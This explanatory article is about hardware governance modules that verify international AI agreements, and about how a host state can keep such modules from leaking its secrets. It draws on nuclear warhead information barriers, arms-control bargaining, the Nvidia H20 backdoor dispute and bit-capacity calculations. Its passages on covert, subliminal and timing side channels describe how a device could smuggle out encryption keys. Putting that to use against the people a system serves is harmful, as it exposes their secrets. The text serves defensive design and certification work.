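# Keeping a jointly inspected AI governance module from leaking the host's secrets

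## The governance module and the host's fear of espionage

An AI governance module is a device that sits outside the chips in an AI data centre, observes what they compute and reports whether the computation follows an agreed rule. Researchers have proposed such devices mainly for agreements between rival states, which may refuse to limit their own AI programmes unless they can check that the other side does the same. The host is the party whose chips, models and workloads are checked; much of the literature calls it the "prover". The inspector, or "verifier", is the party that wants evidence of compliance. Both examine the module before it goes into service, and both have reason to distrust it.

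An inspector can learn little about a host's AI work from a distance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that finding a data centre does not show how its owner uses it, and that tests of public AI products miss whatever the owner keeps private. The inspector therefore wants equipment on the host's premises, next to the host's most valuable secrets, and the host has to consider whether that equipment could also be used for spying.

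Suppose two states agree to run only declared models in their largest data centres. A declared model is one that its owner has registered and tested for dangerous abilities. The host's centre holds ten thousand AI chips. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the chips constantly exchange data over network links. The two states attach a module to those links. Once a day the module gives a compliance answer, which is yes if only declared models ran and no otherwise.

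The arrangement uses standard cryptography. A hash is a short code, commonly 256 bits long, that a public formula computes from data of any length; nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same code. A commitment is a short code that fixes data without revealing it, so that someone can check the data later. The host can make one by hashing its model together with a long random number, which stops the inspector from testing guesses against the code. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly that message. In the example, the host hands over a commitment to each declared model, and the module compares the traffic with the committed models. The module signs its daily answer so that the inspector knows the answer came from the module.

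### What the module can pick up

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring device. A network tap copies digital data, or a random sample of it, as it passes between servers or individual chips. An analog sensor records physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emission. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a "guarantee processor" between each AI chip and everything it connects to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this processor as having local access to all information and instructions going to and from the chip.

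The links of the example data centre carry nearly everything the host would want to hide. When the host loads a model, its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) cross the network. When the model serves users, their prompts and its outputs cross the network too. During training, chips send each other batches of data and a stream of corrections to the weights. A power meter on the same racks would show when a training run starts, how long it lasts and when it stalls. The host could encrypt its links, but the module would then need the keys to check anything.

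These secrets differ enormously in size, and size decides how much a leak must carry before it does harm. The figures below are rough.

| Secret | Size | What it gives a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits | A working copy of the model |
| A million user conversations of 4 kilobytes each | 4 gigabytes | Users' private and commercial data |
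| An encryption key | 256 bits | Whatever the key protects |
| A site's location, to the square metre | 49 bits | A target, if the rival did not know the site |
| A training setting, such as a learning rate | 10 to 30 bits | A shortcut past costly experiments |
| Whether training of a successor model has begun | 1 bit | Warning of the host's next move |

The small entries deserve as much worry as the large one. If a rival's hackers have already stolen an encrypted two-terabyte copy of the weights, they need only the 256-bit key to turn it into a working model. A module that leaks data too slowly to release the weights in its lifetime might still leak the key in an afternoon.

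### Certification and authentication

The host wants certification, the assurance that the module is safe to have on site and cannot reveal secrets, while the inspector wants authentication, the assurance that the module is genuine and its reports are true. Both terms come from work on equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads.

Baker and colleagues suggest separate safeguards for the host and the inspector. For the host, they suggest simple, open-source designs that both parties vet and that are the same for everyone. The host would also watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices for additions, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what the devices can communicate and how much. The inspector would want a supply chain it trusts, its own vetting, and enclosures that show tampering or, better, resist it.

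Much of this serves both parties. The conflict begins when the host wants to open the module running in its hall, because a clean sample from the same batch does not prove that this unit is clean. The flexHEG design shows why the inspector would object. Its sealed enclosure detects any attempt to break in and wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the module uses to sign its claims, so a module the host has opened can no longer sign them. Without that protection, the host could open the module, copy the key, and sign a "yes" every day regardless of what had run.

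Checking the seals also creates a risk for the host, because the inspector has to send people into its data hall, where they may see things the host wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a long-standing practice from nuclear arms control, in which the host's representatives accompany the inspectors at all times. Escorts are less help with encrypted reports. Encryption could stop a third party from reading the module's findings in transit to the inspector, but it would also stop the host from reading what was leaving its own building.

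### Kinds of harm

A module can leak the host's secrets even when it works exactly as agreed. For example, if the parties agreed to a daily table of how much computing each declared model used, instead of a plain yes or no, the inspector could infer the host's research priorities from it. Searching the hardware would not uncover this problem, because it lies in the declared output, which is everything the parties have agreed may leave the module.

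A covert channel is any path by which the device passes on information that the agreement does not allow it to share. A hidden radio would be one. The timing of the module's answers could be another, because the module could send each correct answer a few milliseconds early or late and so spell out a key bit by bit. A covert channel hidden inside a valid, permitted message, such as a digital signature, is called a subliminal channel.

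A side channel carries information through a physical effect, such as timing, power draw or radio emission. Even without ill intent by the designer, a module's power consumption may vary with the data it processes, and a person with a sensitive meter on the same supply line could learn something from the variation. Side channels and covert channels overlap, since a designer who makes the power draw vary on purpose has built a covert channel out of a side channel. The difference still matters to the host, because reading the design may expose a deliberate trick but miss an accidental emission. In his talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the concept, proposes masking accidental leaks by surrounding the device with electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise. He thinks it should be possible to list every way of extracting information from an enclosed volume and block each one, though he says that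 securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attack is less clearly possible than writing software without exploitable bugs.

A module on the network links could sabotage the host without sending anything out, by slowing the traffic, corrupting a training run or shutting down chips in a crisis. Its maker would need a trigger, and often a way to reach the module from outside. Baker and colleagues note that keeping the devices off the internet guards against both leaks and sabotage, because the devices cannot easily transmit to the inspector and the inspector cannot easily send one message to many of them at once. Sabotage is hard to separate from enforcement in designs that can block a forbidden workload, since the same switch serves both purposes. Davidad proposes that the hardware limit the owner's computing only under openly disclosed policies. The module in the running example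 only reports, so its host can fairly insist that it contain no such switch.

### Why the designers expect suspicion

People who propose these devices take the danger seriously. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, someone could build network taps or sensors with "hidden functionalities for espionage or sabotage", and they call those precautions challenging. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list 25 design goals. The second is access to the chip's workload data, and the eleventh is "No surveillance/control backdoors", a backdoor being a concealed means of entry or control. A device that can read workload data already has the access it would need to spy on the host, which the eleventh goal forbids.

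Davidad's first requirement is that the owner can trust the device not to help any authority watch the system covertly, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware" (the code built into the device). The condition about updates is hard to meet. Petrie and colleagues imagine that modules might have to install new firmware about every three months to close security holes and adopt changed rules, so a host that inspected the code in January would be running different code by summer. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update only if enough stakeholders named in advance approved it. This protects a host if it has a veto, but much less if the other stakeholders can outvote it.

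### The same problem in arms control

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this kind of suspicion has blocked most attempts to limit weapons. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to reveal cheating (transparency) without giving the monitoring side too great a military advantage (security). Inspections that provide enough transparency often compromise security too much.

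They put this into a bargaining model with one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* to arm in secret and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. When the monitoring side relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here δ, a number below 1, discounts the future, and *S* is the total surplus both sides save by avoiding arming and conflict. *W* is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, and *V* is what it gets after the deal collapses. The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the other state could offer, weighted by the chance that the cheater is caught and loses it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Letting inspectors in raises τ, which helps sustain the deal. But in Coe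 and Vaynman's model, inspection can also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's. If that shift is large enough, the monitor does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and no level of access works for both.

The clearest case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the invasion of 2003. To confirm that the weapons programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. This precedent gives the host of a governance module reason to fear both that inspections will serve as cover for espionage and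 that its reluctance to allow them will make it look guilty.

Britain between the world wars had a much smaller secret to protect. Its Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, a shortage that was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know about it. This secret is near the bottom of the table above, close to a single yes-or-no fact.

In the 1980s the superpowers worked around this problem in their talks on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The later offer limited intrusive access to one production plant and included a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides understood that some violations could go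 undetected, but they signed the treaty anyway. The compliance answer follows the same logic of releasing one agreed fact and accepting somewhat weaker evidence.

Coe and Vaynman's cases concern armies and missiles, and their account of motives relies on archives and captured recordings that others might interpret differently. Their argument still applies fairly well to AI, because they found that agreements were easiest to make when each side could monitor the other from outside, using satellites or spies to count large objects, and AI models can't be counted that way. They add that a third party with full access that disclosed only whether the host complied would in principle remove the conflict, if both sides trusted it. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would trust any organisation that far, and propose the flexHEG as a mechanical third party instead, which shifts the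 host's distrust to the hardware.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China has already expressed this kind of distrust toward a supplier of AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over its H20 chip and demanded an explanation of "backdoor security risks". Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. About two weeks before the summons, according to CTV News, the Trump administration had allowed sales of the H20 to China to resume.

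Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. The following week it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. The company argued that any attacker who finds a backdoor can exploit it, and cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It accepted monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to run, but rejected controls built into the chip.

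The regulator's public case rested on what American politicians wanted and what American experts thought possible, which did not show that the H20 contained a backdoor. A denial from the manufacturer could not settle the question, because there was no jointly agreed design to compare the chips with and no procedure by which a Chinese customer could confirm that a hidden function was absent. The suspicion did not end Chinese demand for Nvidia's products. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects, some only planned, involving restricted Nvidia processors. Nvidia, however, says that export controls have in effect shut it out of China's data-centre market.

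Location tracking has become ordinary company policy outside China. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Operators use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are at authorised sites. Nvidia says the purpose is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

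None of this proves the Chinese regulator right about the H20, because the accusation concerned something concealed and Nvidia openly describes its Fleet Intelligence software. But the features Nvidia defended in August 2025 were optional and under the user's control, and by the end of 2026 these customers no longer had a choice. A foreign host that took an H20 apart in 2025 and found nothing hidden could not have learned from that what its supplier would require sixteen months later.

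## Information barriers in nuclear warhead inspection

Nuclear weapons laboratories have tried for more than thirty years to build an instrument that a suspicious host would allow near its most valuable secrets. Past treaties did not need one. American and Russian agreements limited missiles and bombers, which are fairly easy to observe, and assigned a number of warheads to each, as Perry (2025) explains in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Inspectors under START and New START, two treaties on long-range weapons, carried radiation detectors, but only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues note in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that the procedures never included measuring a warhead.

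A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would probably need such measurements, because a state could otherwise hand over dummies for dismantling and keep its weapons. But the radiation that identifies a warhead also carries information about its design. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, reviewed every measurement method they could think of. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) records their conclusion that each method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They turned to an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and releases only an agreed non-secret result.

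### From a sealed container to a coloured light

MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2010) describe such a system in *The Attribute Measurement Technique*. The host puts a closed container into a chamber with two kinds of detector. One sorts gamma rays by energy to show which isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass) the object contains. The other counts neutrons, from which a computer can estimate the mass of plutonium. Electronics inside the barrier turn the readings into quantities that the host may regard as secret, and compare each quantity with a non-secret threshold that both parties have agreed on. Only the yes-or-no result of each comparison passes through a last set of components to a panel outside. A green light means the object has the agreed property, or attribute, and a red light means it does not.

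AVNG, a Russian-built system of this type, tests whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material. MacArthur (2001) describes a Los Alamos design that also tests whether the plutonium is metallic.

The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a stored fingerprint of a warhead of the same type. The best-known template system, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) of Sandia National Laboratories, reduces the gamma-ray spectrum to 16 numbers. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, use 12 in a prototype built at Princeton. If *N*ᵢ is the number of gamma rays that the device counts in energy band *i*, and *T*ᵢ is the number in the template, the device computes

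χ² = Σ (*N*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

and shows a pass if the result is below an agreed limit. With a limit of 30, random variation would make a genuine object fail about once in a thousand measurements. The group measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball a hundred times, and it passed every time.

A template system is harder to fool than an attribute system because a fake has to match the whole template instead of only clearing a few thresholds. But a template system has to store the secret fingerprint between inspections, and the inspector needs some assurance that the template was made from a real warhead.

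An information barrier that shows the inspector only a single light can still reveal more than the host intends. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated a hypothetical treaty item containing caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and assumed that the host wants to hide which of the two is present. The barrier counts gamma rays in one energy band and shows "valid" if the count falls within an agreed range. The identity of the second isotope is at most one bit of information. With a poorly chosen range, the light could in the worst case reveal nearly 0.8 of that bit, because the count used to separate real items from fakes also depends on the hidden isotope. A narrower range leaked very little and still helped the inspector recognise a real item.

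The inspector, by contrast, complains of seeing too little. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede that red and green lights inspire little confidence, because a display limited enough to protect secrets also provides little evidence. They therefore propose an instrument with two modes. In the open mode, the parties measure a non-secret object with the doors open and the full readings on a screen. In the secure mode, they close the doors and see only the lights. This reassures the inspector only if the instrument measures the same way in both modes, so the designers must ensure that no signal reaching the detectors reveals which mode is on. Otherwise, the detectors could work properly in the open mode and misreport in the secure mode.

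### Why the instrument stays with the host

An instrument that has measured a warhead may retain traces of the reading in its memory or its parts. The host therefore treats the instrument as secret and generally does not let the inspector examine it again or take it away. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues describe the problem this creates for the inspector in a paper in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop that the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management helped to organise. A chip could contain a hidden change that stays dormant through every test and acts only during the real inspection, perhaps at a certain temperature or once its transistors have aged. Without access to the used instrument, the inspector lacks the best evidence of such tampering.

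All the inspector's checks must therefore come before the measurement, which is also when the host wants to make its own. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that both parties will insist on the last private inspection, and only one can have it. They propose that the parties design the instrument together and that the host then certify several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes another home to dismantle. The copy used for the measurement stays with the host. Both parties would have to watch the copies without interruption in the meantime, and the three researchers admit that the practicalities are "not well understood".

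They also consider whether the host has the stronger position, since it demands total confidence that nothing leaks while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in the result. This advantage is limited because most such treaties are reciprocal, so today's host will be the inspector on the next visit, and because either party can veto a design it dislikes.

In practice the host usually supplies the equipment. Under the plans Shea describes, each instrument would come from factories in the country where it would be used, and that country would certify it against espionage. The IAEA could not apply its normal authentication methods, and Shea calls finding a substitute the agency's most challenging task. Philippe, Barak and Glaser agree in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a host-supplied barrier makes certification relatively straightforward but authentication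 extremely difficult.

They suggest that the opposite arrangement may have more potential than people assume, and it turns the rule about used instruments into a protection for the host:

1. The inspector supplies a barrier whose only output is a single bit, pass or fail.
2. The host takes custody of it in the inspector's presence and may calibrate it.
3. The host measures its warheads while the inspectors are present, obtains the results and commits to them without showing them.
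4. The barrier now belongs to the host, which can run any test it likes, including repeating the measurement or destroying the device.
5. Once the host is convinced that the barrier was honest, it reveals the results.

If the barrier operates inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, a dishonest inspector can extract secrets only by building a device whose pass or fail result reveals something other than what was agreed. An honest host has some defence, because it knows that its warheads are genuine and would notice an unexpected fail before releasing the result. But if the host withholds the result, the inspector cannot tell whether the device was built to spy or the warhead was fake.

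### Trials since the 1990s

In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to place material from dismantled weapons under international inspection. Much of this material still had secret shapes or compositions, and Shea writes that the two states could have taken decades to convert it into non-secret forms. The parties chose attributes over templates and settled on the three that AVNG measures, with a minimum mass that they would set for each site. They decided not to confirm that the objects were warhead parts, because they thought the security risk too high. The inspectors would have learned only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium.

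After nearly 200 meetings, the working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. By then, new governments in Washington and Moscow had other priorities, and they ended the initiative without an agreement. The experts had not settled how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the states might need 18 months to review it. The group preferred to have the states build several copies, so that the agency could take one away and seal the rest.

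Work on the initiative's instrument continued. All three parties contributed to the initial design, the United States paid for the system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov, built it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). A three-day trial took place there in June 2009 (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, *AVNG System Demonstration*, 2010). The instrument stood in a radio-shielded room in a secure area. The American observers sat elsewhere on the site, in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements.

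To check that the video was real, the observers handed over an object each morning that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also phoned at times they chose and asked the operators to smile and wave. On one occasion, they chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

The Russian laboratory had made four plutonium sources for the tests, weighing between 1 and 3.5 kilograms and with different isotope ratios. Another source contained no plutonium but emitted neutrons and gamma rays to imitate it. The lights showed the correct result every time. Grooves in the containers marked their contents as non-secret. To simulate a secret object, the operators filled in the grooves, removed the external screen, closed the doors and measured again. They also tested opening a door in secure mode, pressing the emergency stop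 and cutting the power, and the system shut down as designed each time.

These results show that the instrument worked and that it failed safely. They show much less about whether two parties that distrust each other could rely on it, because the Russian laboratory built, ran and filmed it. The Americans, in another room, could confirm that the film showed that day's measurements, but they had no comparable way to check the electronics for hidden functions.

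American laboratories developed their own systems in parallel. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) records that Sandia developed TRADS, an attribute system, for a planned START III treaty and tested it in 1999 at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles American warheads. Sandia developed TRIS between 1999 and 2001. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* describes weaknesses in the first version of TRIS. The unit that sorted gamma rays by energy sat outside the protected enclosure, and one internal chip held data that no software check covered. Sandia finished a second version in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third. The third version keeps the division between a "red side", which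 handles everything sensitive, and a "black side", which lets only non-sensitive messages through.

In the early 2000s, American experts demonstrated an attribute system to a Russian delegation. According to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, they wanted to show that they could determine the attributes of a classified plutonium item without releasing sensitive information. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how the visitors chose a sample for a second measurement and saw the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. The visitors could approach the equipment only after the operators had switched it off. Glaser and colleagues mention a single case in which the authorities certified an American barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors. Their description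 fits this demonstration, and they add that the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In June 2009 they first field-tested two jointly designed information barrier prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The barrier checks only whether the proportion of plutonium-239 is above an agreed level. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, a change to make the analysis more accurate, and a second round of tests on standard samples in 2014. The team wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and low-level assembly code to see which version was easier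 to authenticate. The two governments stress that the device is a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection.

A role-reversed exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 shows how protecting the host's secrets can weaken the evidence. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge whether seals and radiation detectors would work on the containers, or whether the host could "spoof" the measurement. They left without a suitable plan for inspecting the site.

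In all these trials the host built the instrument or helped design it, so none tested whether a host could clear a device that its rival had built. In the nearest case, a second Russian laboratory, VNIITF, evaluated the trusted processor that Sandia had made for information barriers. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) report in *Trusted Processor* that VNIITF used this experience to develop its own processor.

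As of 2020, Glaser and colleagues knew of no information barrier that an inspector had successfully authenticated. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), an account of a workshop for officials, still lists among its topics how to verify warheads without endangering classified information.

### Equipment that needs less trust

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes Sandia's newer Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier. The host supplies the hardware for the red side, where the secret data are, and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side to receive the result. The host therefore knows that the hardware next to its secrets contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows which calculation the hardware is supposed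 to perform. The inspector still has to trust that the host's hardware runs the firmware faithfully, and the host still has to check the firmware for ways to encode a message in the permitted answers.

*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a Princeton group's radiation detector built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspection, so they had no reason to add a backdoor for that purpose. This should greatly reduce the fear of a backdoor in the original design, though both parties would still have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the particular chip or swapped it for a modern imitation.

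Glaser and colleagues combined this processor with templates on punched cards, which store data as holes. Each card holds 512 bits, of which 288 encode the template's twelve numbers, 208 are padding that the host chooses freely, and 16 are for detecting reading errors. The host makes the card in private. At the first inspection, the device reads the card and displays a 512-bit hash, which commits the host to the template. The padding serves as the random number that protects the commitment against guessing. The parties then measure a reference warhead, which the inspector might pick from a deployed missile. If it matches the card, they accept the card for future inspections, and each time the inspector checks that the displayed hash is the same.

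Simple electromechanical equipment can read a card, which makes the reader easier to authenticate than an electronic one. The device holds the template in working memory only while switched on. The host can also lay a mask with small windows over the card to show the inspector selected holes and hide the rest. One mask, for example, would let the inspector confirm that the template has fewer than 8,192 counts in each of four energy bands without seeing the exact numbers.

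The time a measurement takes is a possible side channel. The device stops after recording exactly 262,144 gamma rays, which took two to three minutes with the plutonium objects the group tested. A strongly radiating object reaches that number sooner, so an inspector who timed the measurement could learn something about the object. The group suggests that the device wait until an agreed time before showing any result.

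### Measuring without recording the secret

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret, so there is no recorded secret to protect, as there is with an information barrier.

The INMM paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, somewhere between 1 and 100, without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets and says that each contains 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each without learning how many marbles the cups held. If the cups differ, she could have filled each bucket to match a particular cup, but half of the time Bob will pair them the other way and get totals other than 100. Over five rounds,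 he would catch her cheating with a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors behind it. The design that the group simulated has 367 detectors. Each is a vial of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so it needs no electronics. Before the inspection, the host secretly "preloads" every detector with bubbles, using few where a genuine warhead would let many neutrons through and many where it would block them. After the exposure, a genuine warhead should leave every detector with about the same total, *N*max, which the parties agreed on in advance.

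Random variation in the neutron counts could still reveal something about the design, because larger counts fluctuate more. The host therefore adds noise to the preload. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If a genuine warhead contributes *m* counts on average at a detector, the host draws its preload from a Poisson distribution with mean *N*max − *m*. The total then has mean and variance *N*max for any *m*, so neither the totals nor their scatter reveal anything about the design. In the group's simulations, an *N*max as low as 1,000 was enough to expose the removal or replacement of a large amount of material.

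The inspector guards against cheating by randomly choosing which preloaded set of detectors to use on each object. Philippe, Barak and Glaser show that the inspector's odds of catching a fake improve when a host presents many warheads of one type. Suppose the host claims 25 objects are identical to a reference warhead and prepares 26 sets of detectors, one of which it has tailored to a single fake. The fake escapes only if the inspector pairs it with that set, a chance of 1 in 26, so the inspector catches it about 96% of the time. The three also report a first experimental demonstration of the technique.

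After an honest test the detectors contain nothing secret, so the inspector can examine them, which removes the main handicap of an information barrier. The inspector cannot look at the preloads beforehand, because they are a negative image of the secret, but the random pairing makes it risky for the host to rig them. An article by GlobalSpec is therefore only partly right to object that the preloading and the detectors are off-limits to the inspector and that this undermines the authenticity of the measurement.

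The greater danger is to the host, because the method protects its secrets only if the host makes no mistakes. If a technician misaligns a genuine warhead or puts the detectors in the wrong place, the counts no longer cancel out, and the remaining image may show part of the design. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the host could add a commitment step to guard against such accidents. They also note a trade-off with information barriers, which use complicated equipment to produce a very simple output. Their own detectors are simple but produce a complicated output, which the host must be sure is harmless.

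### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, the superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and states accepted foreign inspectors and equipment close to sensitive information. These precedents are more encouraging about access to sites than about a governance module. The closest nuclear equivalent to such a module is an instrument that reads the secret itself, and states have not yet relied on one to verify warheads under a treaty. Baker's conclusion also depends on someone first developing private and secure ways to inspect AI hardware, and the equivalent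 problem for warheads remains unsolved.

A warhead hardly changes between inspections, so a template that the parties validate once can serve for years. An AI developer may deploy a new model every few weeks, and each one would need a new commitment and a check that the commitment belongs to a model the agreement allows. Nuclear researchers have begun to work on records that can be updated. Perry proposes a "warhead passport", a chain of commitments that follows each weapon through its life, with a digital proof at each step that the change complied with the treaty. Matching is simpler for AI models because copies of a model's weights can be identical to the last bit. Two warheads of the same type always differ slightly, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance.

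Continuous monitoring is riskier for the host than a single inspection. A barrier that measures one warhead releases one bit, but a module that reports one bit a day releases 365 in a year, which gives a dishonest designer many more chances to hide a message in the sequence of answers. Daily reporting also deprives the host of its best safeguard, which is to withhold the result until it has taken the device apart, as it can with the one-time barrier of Philippe and colleagues. The host could replace the modules regularly and dismantle the old ones, but it would discover a leak only after the secret had got out.

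The low-tech solutions are hard to apply to AI hardware because of the volume of data. The Princeton device handles about 2,000 gamma rays a second, while a single link between AI chips can carry hundreds of billions of bits in that time. A 1970s processor could not inspect such traffic, though it might be fast enough to check that only a well-formed daily answer leaves the module. Bubble detectors would not work either, because the physical method depends on neutron counts adding up in the detector. Digital zero-knowledge proofs are the closest equivalent for computations.

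The two-mode test would be easy to imitate in a data centre. The parties could run a public model on the monitored chips, let the inspector see all the traffic, and compare the module's answer with what they both know to be true. AVNG's designers could at least make sure that no signal reaching the detectors revealed which mode was on. But a governance module reads the traffic, so hidden code in it could recognise the public model by its weights and behave correctly until the host ran its own models again.

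## How much a limited output can reveal

Tests alone cannot reassure the host if hidden code can pass them all and misbehave later. The host can instead assume that the module is malicious and limit what leaves it. A module that can send only a few bits can reveal no more than that, whatever code it runs, and the host can calculate the limit without understanding the electronics. The host will underestimate the limit if it overlooks any way in which one report can differ from another.

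### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who can tell *M* possible messages apart learns at most log₂ *M* bits from receiving one of them. Suppose the module sends *n* reports and each can take *k* values. There are *k*ⁿ possible sequences of reports, so the whole series carries at most

log₂ *k*ⁿ = *n* log₂ *k* bits.

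A daily yes or no has *k* = 2, which gives 365 bits a year. If the module can also send each report at any of *T* distinguishable times, each report has *kT* possible forms and the limit rises to

*n*(log₂ *k* + log₂ *T*) bits.

The timing of an answer can reveal more than the answer itself. If a module sends a one-bit answer each day and can send it at any second, it has 86,400 possible sending times, which can carry another 16.4 bits.

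An honest module usually reveals less than the limit. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, measure its leak by the entropy of the output, the average surprise in each answer:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. If the host complies on 99 days out of 100, the inspector nearly always expects a yes, and the average answer carries only 0.08 bits. Over a year that comes to about 29 bits, all of them about compliance, which the host agreed to reveal.

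A malicious module could ignore compliance and use its answers to send a key, with "yes" for 0 and "no" for 1. It is limited only by the channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can carry however the messages are chosen. Here the capacity is one bit per answer. A host that distrusts the module should plan for the capacity, because the entropy applies only to a module that works as agreed.

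### Large secrets and small ones

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to send at one bit per second. A 256-bit key would take 256 days at one bit per day. The table applies the formula to the host's two-terabyte model and to the key that encrypts it.

| What the module can send | Most it can leak in a year | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 2 terabytes of weights |
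|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no once a month, at a fixed time | 12 bits | 21 years | 1.3 trillion years |
| Yes or no once a day, at a fixed time | 365 bits | 256 days | 44 billion years |
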